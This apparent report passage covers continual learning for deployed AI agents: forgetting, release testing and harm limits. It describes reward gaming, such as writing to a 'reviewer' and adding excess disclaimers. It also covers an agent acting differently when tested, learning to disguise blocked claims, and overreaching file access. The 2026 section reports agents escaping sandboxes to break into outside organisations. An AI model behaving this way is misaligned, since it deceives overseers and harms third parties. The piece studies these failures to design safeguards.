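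Finally, Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, or at least half a million a day, and each one updates a few numbers that are easy to interpret. The shop has only 300 conversations a day to train billions of weights, which also hold what the agent has learned about grammar, arithmetic and politeness.

### Forgetting old skills

Researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting* when new training damages abilities a model already had. For example, the refund agent might get better at calming angry customers but worse at reading order dates.

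In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Its scores on those benchmarks hardly changed after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on given answers led to similar scores on the new tasks, but the model lost much more of its earlier ability.

Forgetting increased with the model's drift, measured as the KL divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on the new task. Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning causes less drift because the model learns from answers it already gives fairly often, while copying can pull it towards answers it would never have written. But copying causes little forgetting if the answers are close enough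 to the model's own. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels required the least drift, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The old abilities they tested included refusing harmful requests, which fine-tuning often weakens. Supervised training on answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it.

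This is encouraging for a company that trains on the previous day's conversations. It also suggests another drawback of waiting 30 days to learn an outcome, because the old answers may no longer resemble what the current model would write. However, none of these experiments involved months of updates from live users.

Drift isn't always a reliable warning of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more drift went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another it often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each comparison had only six data points, so both patterns are tentative. The shop should measure drift, but it also needs to test the old skills directly.

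### Losing the ability to learn

A model can also lose *plasticity*, its ability to learn new things. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight small models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each language, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight languages, and measured how quickly the copy improved.

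At first, practice with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. It also appeared in three models trained on all the languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task aren't the only cause. The researchers looked inside the models for signs such as nearly inactive units, but none consistently matched the decline.

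Larger models lasted longer. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P⁰·⁸³

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that represents the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The largest model in the study had 314 million parameters, but if the formula holds beyond that, a model with 7 billion would start to decline after about 9 trillion tokens.

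A shop that trains on 300 conversations a day, at 5,000 tokens each, would need thousands of years to reach 9 trillion tokens. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle, and at 5 billion per cycle it would reach that total in about a year. The comparison is rough because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied models learning to predict text, and reinforcement learning may affect plasticity differently.

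During fine-tuning, models have so far shown only a small loss in their ability to learn new tasks. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned maths, programming and general questions in turn, with 20 passes through each dataset, and the later tasks became slightly harder to learn. For most shops, forgetting is the more urgent problem.

### Remedies for forgetting

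**Replaying old data** means mixing examples of earlier skills into each update. The refund agent would keep training on order dates while it learned to deal with angry customers. This takes extra computing time and protects only the skills somebody thought to include.

**Limiting drift** means subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of π₀ matters in live training. If the shop compares each version only with the previous one, 144 small changes can add up to a large one. If it always compares with the first version, a strong penalty will eventually stop the agent from learning anything new.

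**Small add-on weights** are extra numbers trained alongside the original model, which stays unchanged. The most common method is LoRA. The shop can remove the weights to get the old model back, but while in use they can change its behaviour as much as ordinary training would. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with LoRA alone in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding replay and a weak drift penalty cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task just as well. With a penalty ten times as strong, forgetting almost disappeared, but the models learned slightly less.

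Those experiments used supervised training. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning on fresh data, removing the drift penalty usually made little difference. A shop that trains its agent on fresh conversations may therefore need only a weak penalty, while one that trains it to copy answers corrected by staff should also use replay.

**A frozen model with a learned decision layer** avoids changing the language model at all. OLIVIA, the method developed by Yu and colleagues, works with agents that choose from a list of tools. Just before the agent names its next tool, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, u. An unmodified model in effect scores each tool by multiplying u by fixed weights for that tool. OLIVIA replaces these with weights θ that it learns during use, and picks the tool with the highest value of

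θ · u + α · √(uᵀA⁻¹u)

The first part is the expected reward. The second is a bonus for tools that the agent has rarely tried in similar situations. A records these past tries, and α sets the size of the bonus. After each step, OLIVIA updates only the chosen tool's numbers, which takes very little computation.

Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA with two small models on four sets of tool-use tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how well the chosen tools matched a reference list, which a live customer's request doesn't come with. With Qwen3-4B, OLIVIA raised the score from 0.520 to 0.585 on one set and from 0.272 to 0.366 on another. It beat the unmodified agent in all eight comparisons and a method that keeps written notes in seven of them.

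OLIVIA can't make the model forget grammar, but it also can't improve the model's wording, so a refund agent could learn to check the payment record before replying and still describe the result misleadingly.

The decision layer also adapts slowly when conditions change, because it gives old and new observations equal weight. In the simplest case, where the situation is always the same, the expected reward is close to a plain average of past rewards. Suppose that offering a replacement lid has earned an average of 0.9 over 1,000 conversations, and then a faulty batch of lids cuts this to 0.1. The expected reward is still about 0.83 after 100 more offers, and falls to 0.5 only after about 1,000. The shop could give older observations less weight, but the agent would also lose what it had learned about situations that come up only at Christmas.

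## Testing and releasing each new version

Replay and drift penalties make forgetting less likely, but developers still have to check each new version of an agent. Frequent releases keep the training data fresh. They also leave less time for testing, and each version serves fewer people before the next one replaces it.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor produces a new version of Composer as often as every five hours:

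1. **Recording.** Software in the editor records how programmers react to the current checkpoint. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
2. **Scoring.** Cursor's servers turn these records into rewards.
3. **Updating.** The training program works out from the rewards how to adjust all the weights, and changes them.
4. **Testing.** Cursor runs the new version on several sets of tests, including CursorBench, and looks for *regressions*, meaning tasks that it handles worse than the previous version did.
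5. **Deploying.** If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

Composer's two shortcuts, the broken tool calls and the needless questions, came from gaps in the first two stages.

Deploying a new version is itself a technical problem because a full copy of the weights takes up about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of Cursor's infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that a training step changes only some of the weights, so sending just the changes can cut the data about twentyfold. The transfer usually takes under a minute, and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. He was describing simulated training, but Cassano said Cursor uses the same technology for live updates.

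The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch. Cassano called the process "pretty inefficient" because many processors sit idle while Cursor waits for users. His team was trying to shorten the cycle, but he expects to lengthen it again as Composer takes on longer tasks. An agent that works on a task for six hours can't receive a reward for it within a five-hour cycle.

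Tab, the code-completion model, has a shorter cycle:

| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Most versions per day | 12 to 16 | About 5 |
| Data per cycle | 25 to 33 million requests | Billions of tokens |
| Usual wait for a reaction | Seconds | Up to an hour |

The two lengths aren't strictly comparable, because Shomil Jain's figure for Tab covers releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step, while Composer's also includes training and testing.

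### What Cursor has reported

Jackson and colleagues ran their A/B test of Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. In the test, users kept 2.28% more edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%.

The reported results don't include the number of users or interactions, the error margins, the dates, the starting rates or the number of updates between the two versions. It is also unclear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If dissatisfied follow-ups came after 10% of interactions, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate to 9.69%, or about one fewer dissatisfied follow-up in every 320 interactions. A fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.87%. The relative reading seems more likely, since the change in response time must be relative.

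Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor tests changes to the program around the model. Cursor checks what fraction of the code the agent wrote remains after fixed intervals. It also uses a language model to read the user's next message, treating a move to a new feature as a sign of success and a pasted error report as a sign of failure. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising conversations made so little difference that Cursor decided not to use it.

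Later accounts give no comparable results for live training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company still ships improved checkpoints several times a day. In its May 2026 announcement of the model, Cursor credited the improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods, so the model's higher scores don't show what live training contributed. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), a talk about Cursor's methods, describes continuous testing and A/B tests between checkpoints but gives no live results.

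### How much evidence a small improvement needs

A common approximation for the number of interactions needed in each group of an A/B test is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the starting rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 corresponds to two conventional choices. The test should detect a real difference of that size 80% of the time (its *power*), and should report a difference only 5% of the time when none exists (its *significance level*).

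If 10% of interactions lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% gives δ = 0.00313, so

n ≈ 16 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.00313² ≈ 147,000

A more exact formula gives about 142,000. The number is large because chance can easily hide such a small change. Among 10,000 interactions, the number of dissatisfied follow-ups would usually fall between about 941 and 1,059, while the improvement would reduce it by only 31.

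The change in kept edits is easier to detect. If 80% of edits normally stay, a relative rise of 2.28% is 1.8 percentage points, and by the formula, detecting it requires about 7,700 edits per group.

These figures assume that every interaction is independent. In practice, one irritable programmer may send twenty dissatisfied messages. If each user contributes m interactions, and r is the correlation between reactions from the same user, the required number grows by a factor of

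1 + (m − 1) · r

With 20 interactions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and each group needs about 426,000 interactions.

Cursor may well have that many, since Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. The refund shop has 150 conversations a day in each group, so it would need about 980 days to reach even 147,000. In a month, it could reliably detect a fall in complaints from 10% to about 8.2%, but not a much smaller one.

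Frequent releases make each comparison harder. Suppose the 3.13% fall came from 30 equal updates, each contributing about 0.1%. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting one update's contribution would take 900 times as many interactions, or about 132 million per group. Live tests of each five-hour update can therefore detect a severe failure but can't confirm a typical improvement. It would be far more informative to compare this month's version with last month's.

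Tracking many measures also risks false alarms, because on average one in 20 unrelated measures will show a "significant" change by chance. Naman Jain (2026) says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures instead of maximising one.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

A refund agent might tell one customer in 100,000 that a failed payment went through. If the true rate of such an event is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent interactions is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the rates that a clean record leaves plausible:

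(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

After 300,000 interactions without a false statement, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of false statements is below about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 400 million interactions a day could still produce up to 4,000 of them daily.

The shop would need 1,000 days to collect 300,000 conversations, all of which would have to come from the same version. If it released an update every week, each version would handle 2,100 conversations, and a clean record would rule out only rates above 1 in 700. With an update every five hours, each version would handle about 62 conversations, and a clean record would rule out only rates above about 1 in 20.

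Pooling conversations from many versions gives a larger sample, but it only puts an upper limit on the average rate of harm across those versions, and the newest may be much worse than average. The calculation also counts only the harms that someone detects, for example by checking the agent's messages against the payment records.

Small groups of users raise the same difficulty. If 2% of customers are especially easy to mislead, an A/B test with 147,000 interactions in each arm includes only about 2,900 interactions with them per arm. Raising that to 147,000 would take more than 7 million interactions per arm.

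### Safety evaluations of a model that has changed

Simulated tests can supply many more conversations, but their results apply only to the version tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses on this problem. If a government institute tests a model and publishes a report, but the model keeps learning from its users, the report will soon describe a version they no longer use.

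The initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most turn out to have a legitimate reason for asking. Training on their satisfaction gradually teaches it to give in when users object. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

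Something similar could happen to the refund agent. Most customers who insist they have already posted the bottle back are honest and dislike being asked for proof. An agent that learns from their ratings may stop checking, and the January report that says it always checks would then be out of date.

The agent in the initiative's example learns continuously, with no distinct versions. Composer is easier to test because Cursor freezes each checkpoint while it serves users, but there is still little time to test each one. If outside experts took two weeks to evaluate one version of an agent with a five-hour cycle, up to 67 newer versions could have replaced it before they finished.

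The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone must re-evaluate it, keeping detailed logs of what it has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that preserve safe behaviour, and having regulators monitor continuously. It also hopes researchers will learn to check whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals have survived an update. It acknowledges that none of this is fully developed. Developers can already set simple drift limits and keep simple logs, though.

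### Fast tests for every release

A thorough test can take more than half of a five-hour cycle. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The paper used 574 past runs to see how well a smaller set of questions could predict the full score.

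The simplest method that worked well estimates each question's difficulty from earlier runs, sorts the questions by difficulty into as many equal bands as the budget allows, and takes the middle question from each band. With 200 questions, the estimated score was wrong by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 for questions chosen at random. A method that chose each question based on the agent's previous answers reduced the error to 1.0 points. Meta deployed the first method's fixed set anyway, because it is simpler to run and lets developers see which answers changed since the last version. The set also worked about equally well on 299 runs of five other kinds of agent.

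She and Lin measured how closely the small test matched the full score, but not how often the small test missed a regression. With an average error of 1.4 points, it can miss a real drop of 1 point. Even the full score can hide a serious fault. If five of the 519 questions check for false statements about payments, an agent that starts failing all five loses less than 1 point. The refund shop should therefore run all of its tests for serious harm on every release, and use a sample only for the rest.

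Jackson and colleagues check new versions for "significant regressions", but a small test finds few of them. If the current version passes 90% of 200 tests and the new version's true rate is 85%, the difference will fail to reach statistical significance about two times in three. It is safer to approve a version only when the results rule out a drop larger than a set margin. Ruling out a drop of more than 2 percentage points would take about 2,800 simulated attempts by each version, if both really pass 90%. A simulator can run that many attempts, but a day's customers can't provide them.

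Test sets change too. Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, and Robinson suggests replacing a test once models score around 90%. Naman Jain warns that scores are comparable only within one version. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1 of CursorBench and 56.1% on version 3.2. A developer who wants to track drift should run an old checkpoint on both versions of the test before retiring the earlier one.

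Offline tests also miss some faults. He notes that code can pass a grader's check but feel worse to the programmer, which Cursor learns only from live use.

### How slow decline passes every comparison

An agent can get much worse without any single release looking bad. Suppose the refund agent reads order dates correctly 95% of the time, and each update makes customers slightly happier but costs 0.1 points of accuracy on dates. The shop blocks any version that is more than 1 point worse than the one before:

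| Release | Accuracy on dates | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 94.0% | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 30 | 92.0% | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| 144 | 80.6% | −0.1 | −14.4 |

Every release passes, even if the shop measures accuracy perfectly. With a five-hour cycle, the agent could reach the last row in 30 days.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only fixed algorithms until then, but had just proposed letting companies update medical software under a procedure agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues examined a rule that requires each update to improve at least one measure without worsening any other by more than a set margin.

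Whether an update passes depends on which version it is compared with. If the shop compares each update only with the current version, the decline in the table can still happen. Comparing it with the original prevents that decline, but the agent can still lose everything it has gained since. For example, if training raises success with angry customers from 70% to 85%, a later version that falls back to 70% would still pass because it matches the original. The shop should make both comparisons and also compare each update with the best version that has passed a full test.

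Repeated testing also lets some bad updates through by chance. If a test wrongly approves 5% of harmful updates, it would approve about seven out of 144. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, performance often declined gradually under simple approval rules that ignored this risk. Their stricter rules, which limit such errors over the whole series of tests, reduced the decline while still approving most useful updates.

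Those guarantees assume that the population stays the same, so they no longer hold when conditions change, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. For example, a shop can't rely on them in the week after Christmas, when shopping patterns change.

### When to repeat the full tests

The shop could run its full tests whenever the agent has drifted a set amount from the last version that passed them. KL divergence is a convenient measure of drift, but adding up the divergence from each update can give the wrong total, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change's size. If ten updates each cause a divergence of 0.001 and all push the model in the same direction, the total divergence is about 0.1, but adding up the ten values gives only 0.01. The shop should therefore compare the newest version directly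 with the last one that passed the full tests.

An agent can be unsafe even when the divergence is small, because a model can change its answer to one rare question and hardly differ on average. Drift also doesn't reliably show how much a model has forgotten. So the shop should also repeat the full tests at fixed intervals, such as monthly, and after any major change to the agent's tools or instructions. She and Lin similarly recommend running the full set of tests periodically to check the smaller one.

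### Keeping a version to fall back on

Tests will miss some faults, so the shop needs an earlier version that it can restore quickly. It has to keep the old weights together with the matching instructions, tools and settings, and update those instructions when its rules change. For example, a version from March that still offers a 30-day return period isn't safe to restore in June if the period has since changed.

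If a bank's decision reveals a fault that began a month ago, every checkpoint since then may have it, so restoring the most recent one may not remove it. For a model as large as Composer, storing all 144 checkpoints from that month as full copies would take 144 terabytes. Storing one full copy and 143 sets of changes, each a twentieth the size of a full copy, would take about 8 terabytes, although large live updates may compress less well.

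The shop must also remove the faulty version's conversations from the training data, or the next update could teach the same behaviour again. Restoring old weights won't recover a wrongful refund or withdraw an email to the supplier.

Keeping 5% of customers on the retained version makes it useful as a comparison as well as a backup. If complaints rise among all customers, the cause is probably something other than the update, such as a courier strike or a bad batch of bottles. If they rise only among customers on the new version, the update is more likely to be the cause. The retained version would handle 450 of the shop's 9,000 conversations in a month, which is enough to detect a rise in complaints from 10% to about 14% under the new version, but not a smaller rise.

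### A release checklist

This checklist assumes that the shop releases a version every week. The thresholds are illustrative:

| Check | When | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Records and rewards | Before training | More than 1% of conversations have no reward, or the share of discarded conversations rises |
| Behaviour | Every release | The rate of refunds or clarifying questions differs by over 10% from the last fully tested version |
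| Fast tests | Every release | The results can't rule out a drop of 2 points from the current version |
| Tests for serious harm | Every release | The agent makes one false statement about a payment or a fault in 1,000 simulated conversations |
| Drift | Every release | KL divergence from the last fully tested version passes its limit, or 30 days have gone by since the full tests |
| Total change | Every full test | Any important skill is over 3 points below the best fully tested version |
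| First customers | First day, with 5% of requests | Staff confirm one false statement, or the agent can't complete ordinary refunds |
| Fallback | Every week | Staff can't restore the retained version within 15 minutes |
| Late outcomes | Every month | Disputes are clearly more common than under the retained version |

If a new version is stopped before release, the current version keeps serving customers. If it is stopped after release, the retained version replaces it. If the drift check fails, the new version has to wait until it passes the full tests.

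Some of these checks are weak by themselves. The first day covers only about 15 customers, which is enough to expose a broken payment tool but not a slight change in honesty. RLinf suggests starting with users who have agreed to try new models. This is fairer to everyone else, but these users may be unusually tolerant.

The shop should set the thresholds before it sees any results. OpenAI might not have released its flattering GPT-4o update, despite the good A/B test results, if it had had a written rule that expert testers' doubts could block a release.

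Software can watch for some of the stop conditions between releases. Heule and Katz say that Cursor's alerts go off when unexplained tool errors pass a fixed limit, or when expected errors rise well above the normal rate for that tool and model. If the shop recalculated the normal rate for every new version, a slow rise in expected errors across versions would never trigger the second kind of alert. The shop should use the retained version's rate instead.

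## Limiting harm to customers and third parties

A release checklist stops a bad version only after someone notices a fault. By then the refund agent may have paid the wrong customer or written to a supplier. The shop can reduce that damage by limiting what the agent may do, how often and to whom. The best limit depends partly on where the errors come from.

### Where live failures come from

Any deployed agent makes mistakes, whether or not it is learning. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that an engineer asked to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed one access token but read the whole file containing it, which also held production passwords and a login for a personnel system. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. In a second case, a company's official connection kept an assistant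 out of some internal documents. An employee asked whether another route would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

NordLayer, a security company, found both cases with its own monitoring product. Neither case includes evidence of live learning. A NordLayer expert attributes the repetition to agents not retaining rules between sessions, and a model with frozen weights would have that problem too. The companies using these assistants bore the risk, but a refund agent that opens a customer's whole record to check one order could expose that customer's address in the same way.

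Exploration adds errors that the operator accepts on purpose. The half-trained refund agent refunded customers immediately with probability 0.1, which means about 30 immediate refunds for 300 requests a day. If a third of them break the shop's rules, the shop pays about $540 a day to learn how immediate refunds turn out. A language model explores mainly through randomness in its choice of words. The shop can reduce that randomness so that the agent sticks more closely to its most probable actions, but the agent will then learn less about the alternatives. Gazi and colleagues stress that experimental replies can also drive a regular customer away, so it makes sense to limit how many each customer receives as well.

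Updates can introduce errors that no earlier version made, as when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during simulated training, a model called Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to raise a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments that had produced them. A shop could discard three days of updates just as easily, but its agent would already have talked to 900 customers.

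The shop can estimate how much each source contributes to harmful errors by randomly assigning customers to three setups. Suppose the retained version makes harmful errors in 1.0% of conversations with its randomness turned down and 1.3% with its usual randomness, while the new version makes them in 1.8% with its randomness turned down. Exploration then adds 0.3 percentage points and the update adds 0.8. The baseline 1.0% would occur without any live training.

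A small shop has too few conversations to measure such differences reliably. It can still investigate individual errors by restoring a copy of its systems to the moment before a mistake and running the old and new versions of the agent from there a hundred times each. If the old version makes the mistake as often as the new one, the update probably didn't cause it.

### Grading actions by whether anyone can undo them

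A shop that trains on live customers needs different limits for different actions:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears a mistake | Limit during live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestion | Yes, the programmer can ignore or delete it | The programmer | Draft only |
| New wording for a refusal | No, but an apology usually helps | One customer | Small share of traffic |
| Refund | Partly, if the shop can reclaim the money | The shop, or a customer who has already spent it | Spending cap |
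| Email to a supplier | No, a correction is only a second email | The supplier | Human approval |
| Deleted record | Only from a backup | The shop and anyone who relies on the record | Simulation only |

These grades depend on the surrounding systems. If the shop's database keeps deleted orders for 30 days, a deletion is easier to reverse than a refund. A code suggestion becomes harder to undo once the programmer has accepted it and shipped the program to thousands of people. Even reading a file can have lasting effects. In the password case, the company could replace its passwords, but it couldn't take back the copies it had sent out. The shop should therefore grade every action the agent's access allows, including those its task doesn't require.

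Human approval works well on a small scale. If one refund request in ten leads to a supplier email, staff have 30 drafts a day to read, which takes an hour at two minutes each. At the same pace, a service that takes a million actions a day and requires approval for 1% of them would need 333 hours of reading a day. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for longer. The refund shop should show the approver the customer's own words beside the draft, because a false claim about two faulty bottles looks reasonable by itself.

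An agent's spending needs more than one cap. If a shop only caps each refund at $100, the agent may learn to split a $180 refund in two, and 300 refunds could still cost $30,000 in a day. The shop can add a cap for each customer and a daily total of, say, $2,000. The payment program should enforce all of these caps, because a model can fail to follow its instructions.

Blocking harmful actions can also teach an agent to disguise them. Suppose a false claim to the supplier earns +1 if it gets through and −1 if the shop's software blocks it. A blunt version that the software blocks 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average. A vaguer version that it blocks only 30% of the time earns +0.4, so training will favour vague claims. Dropping the blocked attempts from the training data doesn't help, because the vague claims that get through still earn a reward.

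Anthropic faced this problem when it built software to block escape attempts in its training environments. The company says it modified the software to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but doesn't explain how. The shop's best defence is to check each claim against the customer's messages before counting a supplier credit towards the reward.

### Constrained learning

Caps and approvals stop a harmful action when the agent attempts it. Constrained learning tries to train an agent that rarely attempts one. It maximises the expected reward while keeping expected harm under a limit:

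maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here C is the harm done in one attempt, measured for example in dollars, and d is the limit. A common method turns the limit into a price, λ, and maximises

E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d)

After each batch of conversations, the training program raises the penalty λ if average harm was above the limit d and lowers it, though never below zero, if average harm was below d. Suppose that refunding a customer immediately, rather than checking the order first, raises the customer's rating by 0.5 and costs the shop $2 more. When λ is 0.1, the net benefit of the immediate refund is 0.5 − (0.1 × 2) = 0.3, so training favors it. If losses then exceed the limit and λ rises to 0.4, the net benefit becomes 0.5 − (0.4 × 2) = −0.3, and training discourages it. The shop only has to choose a limit in dollars, which is easier than guessing the right penalty.

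The limit applies to the average, so it doesn't bound the worst single event. Suppose the shop sets it at $0.50 per conversation. An agent that loses 50 cents every time meets the limit exactly. So does an agent that loses nothing in 9,999 conversations and $5,000 in the next, which at 300 conversations a day would happen about once every 33 days. If harm is never negative, the limit guarantees only that

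P(C ≥ x) ≤ d / x

for any size of loss x. At 50 cents per conversation, a $50,000 loss could still occur up to once in 100,000 conversations.

A stricter version limits the average harm in the worst 1% of conversations. That average is $0.50 for the first agent and $50 for the second, so a limit between those amounts would allow the first agent and rule out the second. A single conversation in that 1% could still cause far more harm than the average, so bounding the worst loss requires a hard cap on the action itself.

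The training program also underestimates rare harm. The second agent causes no loss on about 97% of days, so λ keeps drifting towards zero, as it would for a harmless agent. λ jumps after a $5,000 loss, too late to prevent that loss.

The shop also has to count the supplier's losses in C. Even then, the agent could meet an overall limit by letting the supplier bear most of the harm, so third parties need a separate limit.

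### How exposure multiplies a small error rate

The expected number of harmful actions from one version is

H = N · s · t · q

where N is the number of actions per day across the service, s is the share that the new version handles, t is the number of days it is live, and q is the fraction of its actions that do harm. Take a service with a million actions a day and a version that does harm once in 10,000 actions. If that version handles everything for five hours, it causes

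1,000,000 × 1 × 5/24 × 1/10,000 ≈ 21

harmful actions. At 1% of traffic, it causes about 0.2. The last column of this table assumes that each action is independent:

| Share of traffic | Actions in five hours | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 208,000 | 21 | Almost certain |
| 14% | 29,000 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 5% | 10,400 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 1% | 2,100 | 0.2 | 19% |

The smallest share protects customers best but makes the fault hard to find. A faulty version would have about a four in five chance of doing no harm during its five hours at 1%, and the developer might then release it to everyone. Three days at 1% would raise the chance of at least one harm to 95%, with about three harms expected. Careful staging therefore needs a cycle much longer than five hours.

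A fault that nobody notices can pass from one version to the next. If customers take three days to discover false statements about their payments, a service will have made 300 such statements at full exposure, or 3 at 1% exposure. Stopping the agent can take much less time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can halt its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. At full exposure, this service would cause an average of 0.04 harms in 35 seconds, so detecting faults sooner would prevent far more harm than stopping the agent faster.

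The formula also treats all harms as equal and independent. If the payment service changes its error messages, every refund may go wrong at once. One email to a mailing list can reach thousands of people. A 1% share limits how many actions the new version takes, but not how many people each action affects.

If the new version serves only 1% of customers, the developer also gets only 1% of the possible training data. As a compromise, the developer can set the share separately for each kind of action. For example, the new version might word the replies to 20% of customers and decide refunds for 1%, while the retained version or a person handles everything else.

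### Agents that reached outside organisations in 2026

During the summer of 2026, several AI agents being tested reached organisations outside the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They obtained limited private data and some of the company's credentials, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

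On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after an outside evaluator left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

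More cases came to light in the autumn. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists cases from the industry, including ones involving an Australian service for Medicare statistics, a research organisation's non-public data, and a third party's database that an agent altered.

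California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has faced this problem. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself. They are not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

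OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations too. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments were still paused pending manual review.

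OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model in training gained limited internet access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI later gave the September incident as the reason for the pause. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

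Separately from these pauses, Anthropic has put off pretraining new advanced models for six weeks, but says it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It has also agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings in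 October.

### Lessons for training with outside access

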